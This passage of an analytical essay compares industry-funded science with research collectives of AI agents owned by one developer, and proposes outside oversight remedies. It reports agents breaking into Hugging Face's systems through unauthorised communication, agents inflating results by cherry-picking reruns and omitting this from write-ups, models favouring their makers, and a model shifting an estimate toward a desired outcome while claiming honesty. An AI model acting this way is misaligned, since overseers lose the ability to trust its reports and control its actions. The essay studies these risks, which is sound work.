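Meta is closer to Kehoe's position, though outsiders had less to check its data against. Senators could compare Kehoe's figures for Cincinnati's air with those of a separate sampling network, but academics who got Facebook data through a programme called Social Science One had nothing to compare it with. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that these academics waited almost two years for the data. Several papers had used it before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Meta left them out deliberately, but a deliberate omission would probably have been just as hard for outsiders to detect.

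Meta nevertheless kept its secrets for years rather than decades, because employees leaked documents and the lawsuits came early. AI companies face a further check, since rivals and outside testers can examine any model they release. A company has a commercial reason to show that a competitor's model is unsafe, but much less reason to show that every chatbot makes people lonely or that AI in general lowers wages. The cigarette makers were competitors too, yet Philip Morris objected when Reynolds ran animal experiments whose results might have hurt them both.

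### How much more often sponsored studies favour the sponsor

Famous cases cannot show how often sponsorship biases research, because historians tend to write about the cases that went wrong. To estimate how often it does, researchers collect many studies of similar products and compare the sponsored studies with the rest.

The largest body of evidence concerns medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. For food, Chartres, Fabbri and Bero screened 775 reports in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016) and found 12 that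 made a suitable comparison. They could combine eight of these, covering 340 studies.

| Review | Outcome compared | Sponsored studies were this many times as likely to have it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Results showing that the drug or device worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Cochrane | Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Cochrane | Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
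| Chartres and colleagues | Favourable conclusions about a food or drink | 1.31 | 0.99 to 1.72 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The range for results on harms is very wide because only four papers compared them.

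The interval for nutrition just includes 1, so the result was not statistically significant, but this does not show that food companies' money has no effect. The estimate of 1.31 is almost the same as the one for conclusions about drugs, but it rests on far fewer studies. Chartres and colleagues concluded that their findings "suggest but do not establish" a link. These estimates are not fully independent, because Lisa Bero worked on both reviews and on the 1998 analysis of second-hand smoke.

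The sponsored medical studies did no worse than other studies on the usual measures of quality, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). An editor who checked only the methods could easily have missed this difference.

Industry-sponsored studies do not always report the larger benefit. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger effects in the studies without industry money. This is probably because a company uses animal results to decide whether to pay for human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost it money. Even so, 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached favourable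 conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 without it.

### Why some funding effects are much larger

Studies of meat show a far bigger gap. In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) examined 500 studies of how eating meat affects health. Of the 78 with declared ties to the meat industry, 54 (69%) reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 28 (9%) of the 323 without ties. The remaining 99 had too little disclosure for the researchers to tell whether they had ties.

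Studies with ties were therefore about eight times as likely to favour meat. After adjusting for study quality and design, the researchers calculated an odds ratio of 16.4 (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 35.8). They describe this as "16 times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities, as the BMJ did over second-hand smoke. The ratio of eight is close to the ratios for reviews of second-hand smoke (seven) and sugary drinks (five).

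The contrast with drugs is partly arithmetic. If 70% of independent drug trials are favourable, sponsored trials can be at most 1.43 times as likely to be favourable, because the share cannot exceed 100%. Independent studies of meat rarely favoured it, so the ratio for meat could be much higher.

Sponsors of meat research can also choose among different questions. An unbiased study of whether beef supplies enough iron may favour beef, while an unbiased study of beef and bowel cancer may not. Teimouri and colleagues did not adjust for differences in research question, so their figure probably combines agenda-setting with bias in how researchers answered the same question. Either may mislead a reader who wants to know whether meat is healthy.

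To separate the two, researchers need studies of the same question paid for by different funders. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) uses antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that compared the same drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that Wyeth did not fund.

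Across the whole collection, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. Oostrom found that sponsors' choices of patients, doses and trial lengths explained little of the gap. The gap shrank considerably when Oostrom added unpublished trials. The companies had apparently run fairly ordinary trials and were more likely to publish the ones that came out well.

In 2005 leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial publicly before it started if they wanted to publish it. The sponsorship effect was smaller after that. Other rules and attitudes changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline, but the timing fits Oostrom's explanation.

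### Industrial selection and the heart drugs

Registering trials does little to stop a sponsor from biasing research through its choice of scientists. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and they use the example of heart drugs to show how it can happen without anyone hiding a result.

In 1979 Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent sudden death. He warned that the available drugs could make the heartbeat worse and that most patients needed no treatment. The Harvard group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, judged a drug by whether the heartbeat became regular. They could measure that in days or weeks, while counting deaths took years and cost far more.

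Drug companies approached Morganroth and Winkle. The companies organised a conference on how regulators should test such drugs and had Morganroth chair it. One speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed attended but did not get to present. Morganroth, who had held the same views on method before receiving the companies' money, went on to publish widely and advise regulators. Winkle later noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously, and the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts.

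By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were judging treatments by their effect on heartbeat. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description from the US government's heart institute, doctors still did not know whether suppressing irregular beats helped patients live longer. In 1987 the institute began a full-scale trial that randomly assigned heart attack survivors to a drug or a placebo.

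The trial stopped two of the drugs early, in 1989. According to the final count in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. They also point out that many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which is hard to explain if the companies had simply bought the researchers.

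A simplified example shows how a sponsor can change a field this way. Suppose a field has ten laboratories that each publish two papers a year, and five measure heartbeats while the other five count deaths. A company then gives the heartbeat laboratories enough money to publish ten papers a year each, so they produce 50 of the field's 60 papers. If young researchers train at laboratories in proportion to the papers each one publishes, about five in six will learn to measure heartbeats, and they will teach the method to their own students.

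Holman and Bruner built a computer model along these lines, with 20 scientists who cared only about the truth. Industry money made them more likely to settle on the worse treatment, but only if they started with different methods, because otherwise the sponsor had nobody to favour. This result counts against the common view that a variety of methods protects science from bias.

In the model, public money did not necessarily help. When a public funder rewarded the most productive scientists, it often gave more to those whom industry had already made productive. The community did much better if the funder ignored work that industry had paid for. In practice, a funder may not know which work industry paid for, since researchers often fail to disclose their ties.

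Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, also object that the sponsor in the original model knows from the start whose methods will suit it, which no real company knows. In their version, the sponsor has to learn from each scientist's results whom to fund next, and it still pushed the community towards the wrong answer. A second funder seemed to counteract this by giving out grants at random, regardless of scientists' past output or methods.

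A model cannot show how common industrial selection is. In a 2026 study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as independent ones, a pattern that industrial selection would produce. They could not tell whether the companies' publicity, choice of researchers or better data caused the difference.

### Selective sharing in numbers

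Industrial selection changes what scientists produce, while selective sharing can mislead the public even if the scientists' work stays the same. The example below adapts Weatherall and colleagues' model to the imaginary varnish maker.

Suppose that 50% of floor-layers would develop a cough in a given year without varnish fumes, and that the fumes raise this to 60%. An official doesn't know whether the fumes are harmful and starts with even odds. If they are harmful, a floor-layer is 1.2 times as likely to cough (60% divided by 50%) and 0.8 times as likely to stay well (40% divided by 50%). The official therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 1.2 for each floor-layer who coughs and by 0.8 for each one who stays well.

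The varnish maker runs ten studies with ten floor-layers in each. If the results are exactly average, 60 of the 100 people cough and 40 do not. Multiplying by 1.2 sixty times and by 0.8 forty times gives odds of about 7.5 to 1 that the fumes are harmful. An official who sees all ten studies will probably reach the right answer.

But the results of small studies vary a lot by chance. A study looks reassuring if five or fewer of its ten people cough, which happens 36.7% of the time even though the fumes are harmful. The company can expect about 3.7 reassuring studies, with an average of 4.4 people coughing in each. If it publishes only those, the official ends up with odds of about 5.5 to 1 that the fumes are harmless.

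| What the official sees | Typical odds |
|---|---|
| All ten company studies | 7.5 to 1 for harm |
| Only the company's reassuring studies | 5.5 to 1 against harm |
| The reassuring studies and ten independent studies published in full | 1.4 to 1 for harm |
| Five alarming studies and five reassuring ones | 1.8 to 1 for harm |
| The reassuring studies, with the knowledge that the company ran ten and hid the rest | 4.9 to 1 for harm |

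Ten honest independent studies only just outweigh the company's selection, and leave the official almost as unsure as at the start.

The row with five studies on each side represents a journalist trying to be balanced. Weatherall and colleagues found that this kind of reporting never made policy makers' beliefs more accurate than sharing results at random did, and often made them less accurate. A journalist with no connection to the company could report this way.

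Larger studies make selection much harder. A single study of 100 floor-layers would look reassuring only 2.7% of the time, so the company would usually have nothing to publish. If it instead split the same 100 people into 100 one-person studies, it could publish the 40 or so in which the person stayed well, and a trusting official would calculate odds of more than 7,000 to 1 against harm. No sensible official would accept one-person studies, but the example shows why a sponsor benefits from small ones.

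Adding independent scientists does not always help either. In one version of the model, the sponsor runs no studies and circulates other people's reassuring ones. If independent scientists ran 100 studies of ten people each, about 37 would look reassuring, and the sponsor could send all of them to an official who had time to consult only a few scientists.

The official in the model treats the published studies as if they were all the evidence. Real officials are often more suspicious, and the last row of the table shows how much difference that could make. If the fumes were harmless, about six of the ten studies should have looked reassuring, so an official who learns that only three or four did has good reason to worry. A public register can supply that information even if the company never releases the missing results. OpenAI's disclosure of how many mathematics problems it had tried was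 useful for the same reason.

### The Health Effects Institute

Industry can also pay for research without controlling what happens to the results. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies the health effects of air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and engine makers fund it, usually in roughly equal shares. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who had investigated President Nixon over Watergate.

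The institute limits its funders' influence over its findings in several ways. Its board is independent of the EPA and the car industry. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews each final report and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, whichever side they favor. A car maker that disliked an early result could not cancel the study or withhold its findings.

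The institute's best-known test involved a study it had not funded. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other factors. The EPA relied partly on this work when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

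Herbert Needleman had refused a similar demand from the lead industry, which left outsiders unsure whether to trust him. The Harvard researchers instead gave their data to the Health Effects Institute, which appointed a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the records, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 the team, whose work car makers had helped to pay for, largely confirmed the original finding and so strengthened the case for regulating pollution.

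Other findings favored the industry. In 2002, researchers on a large study funded by the institute discovered that a setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the effect of particles on daily deaths. The corrected estimate was a third to a half lower, though it still showed harm. In 2015, the institute reported that rats breathing exhaust from modern diesel engines had not developed lung cancer. A similar report from a diesel manufacturer's own laboratory would have been much less convincing.

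The Council for Tobacco Research also had outside scientists choose its grants, and its grantees could publish freely. But all the Council's funders wanted cigarettes to look safe, and their lawyers could bypass its scientific board through special projects. The Health Effects Institute's two main funders, the EPA and the car makers, often want opposite answers, since the EPA may have to defend a rule that the car makers oppose. The Institute's scientists also study the sponsors' products directly, which the Council mostly avoided.

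Sharing the cost of trials with other funders would probably not be enough to remove the effect of sponsorship. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 80% of trials that companies funded with others, compared with 92% of those they funded alone. Even that difference may have little to do with sharing the cost, because companies may choose to fund trials alone for the drugs they are surest of.

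Despite its barriers, the institute's sponsors can still influence it, because it consults them when planning its research agenda and needs them to keep paying. But outsiders with enough money can study the same things by buying an engine or sampling the air. In the joint project on the 2020 election, by contrast, Meta provided the data and had to approve every experiment. The project's appointed outside observer called this arrangement "independence by permission", as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note. Even an institute with excellent rules could not study what teenagers see on Instagram unless Meta handed over the records.

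## Would a research collective owned by one AI developer be captured?

Meta controls the records that outsiders need, but the employees who study them can still complain, quit or leak. An AI developer with its own research collective would control the researchers too. Suppose a developer runs ten thousand copies of its best model as research agents on its own computers. A few dozen employees choose the topics and divide up the computing power. The agents design experiments, write papers and review one another's work, and the company decides which papers outsiders may read.

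### Who would decide what the agents study

Parts of such a collective already exist. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, reported that OpenAI had put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a more permanent arrangement called Research City, in which about ten thousand agents share one computing budget. A few hundred of them lead projects, and each leader with funding directs roughly a hundred others.

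One human, called the mayor, governs the city but assigns no work. The mayor announces a topic and a budget, and each leading agent decides whether to apply. Three AI judges score the proposals, one for method, one for value and one for boldness, and the best proposals get computing power. The agents filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens became projects. No human had to act between an announcement and the first reports.

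This closely resembles a public research funder, but the mayor also decides which groups hear about each announcement, writes the judges' instructions and sets the size of the budget. The mayor chose the first subject, asking for improvements to pretraining, the early stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Within that subject, the agents chose their own approach, which was to study whether a large model learns faster if it grows out of a smaller trained one. A later announcement named no subject, and agents took up unrelated topics, so an owner can give agents more freedom if it wants to.

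Station, a smaller system, also leaves the main question to humans. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran it with six agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent chose its own line of research but needed a supervisor agent's permission to abandon it. Every 50 steps, the agents paused to judge whether their work was important, and GPT-5.5 wrote all of those judgements, even for agents that otherwise ran on a rival's model. Du and Chung wanted a fresh opinion, but this design could also let one developer's model influence what a whole collective considers worth studying.

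### What an owner could do that a tobacco company could not

The owner of a collective could set its agenda at least as firmly as Meta's lawyers did. The owner could announce a hundred studies of how chatbots help lonely people and none of whether they make people lonelier. It would also hold the data, because its users' conversations would be stored on its own computers. To stop Victor DeNoble's research, Philip Morris had to tell him to switch off his equipment and kill his rats, and he remembered it. The owner of a collective could easily stop a study by cancelling a computing job, and perhaps no person outside a small team would know that the job had existed.

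The developer also trains the researchers. A tobacco company could only choose which existing scientists to fund, and changing a field that way takes years. A developer can replace every researcher in the collective at once by changing its model.

The developer could bias the agents this way without meaning to. Suppose managers try several versions of the model and keep the one whose reports they find most useful. If they find reports that delay a product launch less useful, they'll tend to keep a version that writes fewer of them. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this with research agents, but the incentive is clear.

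Leaks and lawsuits exposed most of the secrets in the earlier cases, but an AI agent cannot resign, hire a lawyer or testify, and it may not remember a project once the work ends. Human staff could still leak, but a collective that does the work of thousands of scientists might employ only a few dozen people.

Developers also have a good reason to train agents not to defy instructions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. Some 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests they were taking. An agent that would send a suppressed study to a newspaper might also break into a computer if it thought it had a good reason. Training agents not to defy instructions would therefore make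 them safer, but it would also close one of the routes by which suppressed research has reached the public.

### Do models favour the companies that made them?

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. They asked each model to discuss the stories, using 25 kinds of prompt, and had other models score how favourable the replies were. They then checked whether, for example, Claude's replies about Anthropic were more favourable than other models' replies, after adjusting for how favourable Claude's replies were in general. A favouritism score of 1 would mean that a model always gave its own company the most favourable treatment and other companies the least, and 0 would mean no favouritism.

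| Developer | Favouritism towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The results for the last three companies suggest that a developer can avoid this bias. The cause of the bias in the other four companies' models is unclear. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or introduced the bias by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model might have developed the tendency by itself. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favouritism, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better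 at recognising a test.

The experiments in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what a research agent does. A user asked for papers to help choose between an interesting job and a better-paid one at another company. When Anthropic was offering the new job, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more interesting, compared with only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, so this was selective sharing, and a user who saw only one answer could not have noticed it.

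OpenAI's models showed no such bias in the job test, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Finke and Casper got a different result for OpenAI, but they used different tasks. Betley and colleagues also warn against using their tests to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first.

The biases were mostly small, and they were far smaller than the gap between tobacco-funded and independent reviews of second-hand smoke. But nobody had asked these models to defend their makers, and a collective could repeat a small bias in thousands of papers.

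### Would copies catch one another's mistakes?

Five reviewers who each miss a particular flaw 20% of the time will all miss it about once in 3,000 times if their mistakes are unrelated, but could all miss it one time in five if they are copies with the same blind spot. Several papers have evidence on which case is closer to the truth. One of them, *Bounded Loops* (2026), cites an experiment in which two copies of one model worked on a task in sequence. Both copies failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed.

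Using rival developers' models helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, a standard formula shows that averaging their answers is as accurate as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. A thousand models with a correlation of 0.77 would still be equivalent to only about 1.3.

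Models from the same developer are only a little more likely to share errors than models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. Having the same developer raised that rate by 6.6 percentage points in its largest comparison, of 349 models, and by about 2 points in two smaller ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one of the smaller sets, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so better AI researchers would not necessarily be more independent.

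One small test provides some evidence on the other side. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from several developers looked for five defects planted in a document. Claude sometimes missed one and Grok always missed another, but together the models found all five.

Reviewing is also harder than spotting planted defects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) asked ten models to judge computer code that the same ten models had written, half of it correct and half wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. When a model judged a right and a wrong version of the same piece of work, it told them apart 4% to 19% of the time. A collective with this kind of peer review could easily reach agreement without becoming more accurate. *Autonomous Research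 Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also points out this risk.

Shared errors are a reason to distrust any collective of today's agents, including one that a university runs. Favouritism is more specific to a collective with a single owner. Adding agents from rival developers can do more to reduce favouritism than shared errors, because Claude, for example, has no obvious reason to protect xAI.

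### Agents that exaggerate

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Epoch gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how slow Sol's was, and Fable's did not improve performance.

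Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The agents had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty runs will on average be nearly 1.9 points too high. Fable's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model that happened to score well). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the agents' methods sound more original than they were.

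The agents exaggerated their success at the task they had been given, much as a scientist under pressure to publish might. They weren't protecting a company, but such exaggeration could still serve an owner that needs a particular answer. If the owner asked its agents to demonstrate that a product was safe, they would have a reason to exaggerate its safety. Epoch did not test this, so it remains a guess.

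Agents may also be poor researchers even if they are not captured. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the people who had written the papers judged that they made little progress on the answers. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how to review their own work and how much to write, so an owner could not rely on agents like these to follow its wishes exactly.

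Other systems have done better. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings in three published papers whose results Du and Chung had withheld from the agents, while a system built only on OpenAI's models recovered 15.4%. The two systems also differed in other ways, so Station's mixture of models may not explain the gap. The agents still spent a good deal of effort on questions that human researchers found dull or unpromising.

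### What Bell Labs suggests

A research lab with a single owner can do good science. For most of its history, Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephones. Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published the theory of information there in 1948. In the 1960s, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to get rid of a faint hiss in one of the lab's antennas.

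AT&T usually profited from accurate research. It wanted to put transistors in its network, so a false report that they worked would have cost it a great deal of money. It had no stake in how the universe began, so it had no reason to interfere with research on that question. A developer is often in the same position. If its agents report a cheaper way to train models, it will spend money on the method and soon find out whether they were right.

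Research City also handled a question of this kind well. One group of agents reported that growing a large model from a small one could save about 30% of the computing power. Other groups, which had never exchanged a message, tested the underlying claim and did not all agree, so the mayor announced another round of work to settle it. The city offers better conditions for criticism than many university departments do, because some of its agents specialise in trying to refute others and groups lose no budget when an experiment fails.

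Bell Labs was less open when its work threatened AT&T's business. In the 1930s one of its engineers, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark found from company records that AT&T kept such machines from its customers because managers feared that people would say less on the telephone if they might be recorded. AT&T suppressed a product rather than evidence that it caused harm, but the case shows that the company could withhold its laboratory's work to protect its business.

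Bell Labs also depended on outsiders. In 2002 physicists elsewhere noticed that one of its stars, Jan Hendrik Schön, had used the same graph in papers about different experiments. The laboratory asked a committee led by a Stanford professor to investigate, published its damning report and fired him. Other physicists could spot the repeated graph because Schön had published his results in journals. A collective's owner might not publish its papers, and then outsiders could not check them.

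### Why agents could be easier to check than people

Nobody could test what Clarence Cook Little would have said about cigarettes if a cancer charity had been paying him, but experimenters can come close to running that test on an AI agent. Betley and colleagues gave models the same request many times and changed only the company's name, so any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the name. In another test, they gave coding agents a file of answers written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Claude tended to score answers higher when they were labelled as an older Claude model's than when they were labelled as an OpenAI model's. OpenAI's agent favoured the OpenAI label on one of two sets of questions. An instruction to be fair removed Claude's bias but not the OpenAI agent's.

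The ability to run controlled experiments on AI researchers is a serious advantage over human science. A regulator could require a developer to have its AI safety researchers evaluate a rival's model labelled as the developer's own, and the developer's model labelled as a rival's. Törnberg proposes going further and giving identical populations of agents different rules, to see which rules produce more reliable science.

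Agents also leave better records than executives did. Historians had to infer tobacco companies' intentions from scattered memos, whereas Epoch's staff could read an agent's reason for each rerun. Asaria and colleagues cite METR's independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning, published after the July break-in.

The records can still mislead. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on the world's giraffes, and added that the answer would decide whether money went to a good or a bad cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure repeatedly until it reached 36 million, while insisting that its answer was honest. A reader who trusted the model's explanation would miss the reason for suspicion in its changing estimates. Outsiders also usually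 see only a summary of such reasoning, because most leading developers do not release the full text.

### A new theorem and an unwelcome safety finding

Whether the collective would be captured depends largely on whether its owner needs a particular answer. The table compares the Navier–Stokes proof with an imaginary case in which a developer's agents discover shortly before launch that its new model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

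| | The Navier–Stokes proof | The safety finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer does the owner want? | Either, as long as it is correct | That the model is safe to sell |
| Who can check the answer? | Anyone who can run a proof checker | People with access to the unreleased model |
| What happens if the answer is wrong? | Mathematicians may soon embarrass the owner | Customers may be harmed months or years later |
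| What could the owner easily leave out? | Its failures and its methods | The finding itself |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, together with a version that a computer can check. A proof that they never break down would have been just as good for the company. OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate because it badly wanted an answer, but the computer check removed most of the opportunity. A company's research on a question like this should be about as reliable as a university's.

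An owner often wants to know about a safety fault in its model. OpenAI, for example, shelved a finished model after poor test results. If engineers could correct the fault in a week, the company would be glad that its agents had found it before its customers did. But if the correction would take a year and a rival was about to launch, the company would have more reason to suppress the finding, like a varnish maker whose product does not work without a harmful solvent.

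The company could escape an unwelcome finding without faking anything. It might set a thousand agents to look for flaws in that study and none to look for flaws in studies with reassuring results. The agents would probably find some, since every study has weaknesses, and the company could honestly report that the evidence was disputed. The Harvard review funded by the sugar industry was similarly uneven, but a collective could scrutinize every unwelcome result this way within hours. If the agents were copies of the model under test, the company would also be relying on that model to judge itself.

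On questions of this second kind, a collective with no outside checks would be more thoroughly captured than tobacco science was. The cigarette companies never controlled the independent doctors who studied lung cancer, and the companies' own scientists sometimes told outsiders what they knew.

Many questions fall between the two. An owner that learned how to train models with 30% less computing power would want the result to be accurate but hidden from competitors. Its agents' work would then be sound, but nobody else could use or correct it.

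### Remedies

A right to publish is the most obvious protection, but an agent could not exercise it against its owner, so someone else would have to hold it. A developer could agree to send every finished report to an outside committee, which could publish it after, say, 90 days, long enough to repair a dangerous fault. The committee would need the power to withhold a finding that criminals could exploit, such as a way to break encryption. Otherwise the owner would have a good excuse to decide for itself what to withhold.

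The committee would also need to know about studies that were never finished. Research City already records every proposal, and an agent that decides not to apply for funding writes a document explaining why. An outsider could use these records to detect some agenda-setting, for example if agents had proposed forty studies of whether a chatbot makes people lonely and the judges had funded none. But the records would not show topics the mayor never announced.

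Outside replication would catch the kind of exaggeration Epoch found. It is affordable for small studies, since Epoch's experiments cost thousands of dollars, but repeating the work of ten thousand agents would be far beyond the means of most universities. The owner would have to supply the computing power and access to the model, and it could do so slowly or on inconvenient terms. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them record their judgements before seeing one another's. This would help with favouritism more than with shared errors, so people would still have to check the most important results.

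Logs are useful only if they survive and someone outside can get them. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes that every paper by an agent carry a complete record of its reasoning, with a digital signature that would reveal later changes. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and Dogah admits that agents could fill the record with steps that look complete and explain nothing. A signature also would not reveal a deleted project. To detect one, an outside body would need to receive the logs of every run as it happened, including runs that led to no paper. With thousands of agents, nobody could read all the logs, so the body would probably need AI to search them, preferably not the owner's model.

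Evaluators who work inside a company can see evidence the company won't release, as METR did at Anthropic. Evaluators who only read finished reports can find bad answers but will miss the questions nobody asked. To find those questions, they would need to control some of the agents and be free to assign them work the owner had not chosen.

Separately governed funding could provide that share. In Research City the mayor controls a single pool of computing power. If an outside board controlled a tenth of the pool in a collective of ten thousand agents, it could put the equivalent of a thousand agents on neglected questions about the owner's products. The car makers that help fund the Health Effects Institute accept a similar loss of control. Seskir compares publishers, scholarly associations, public funders and AI companies as possible owners of research communities that rely on AI. He finds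 direct control by an AI company the least attractive, because the same firm would control both the strongest models and the place where scientists use them. He adds that a company can supply the model without owning the institution, as long as researchers can take their accumulated work to another supplier.

The board's agents would still have the owner's training if they ran on the owner's model. Station used models from three developers, which shows that the board could use rivals' models instead, at least for work that did not require the owner's own. The board would also need a budget that the owner could not cancel after an embarrassing result, which probably means a multi-year contract or a legal obligation to pay.
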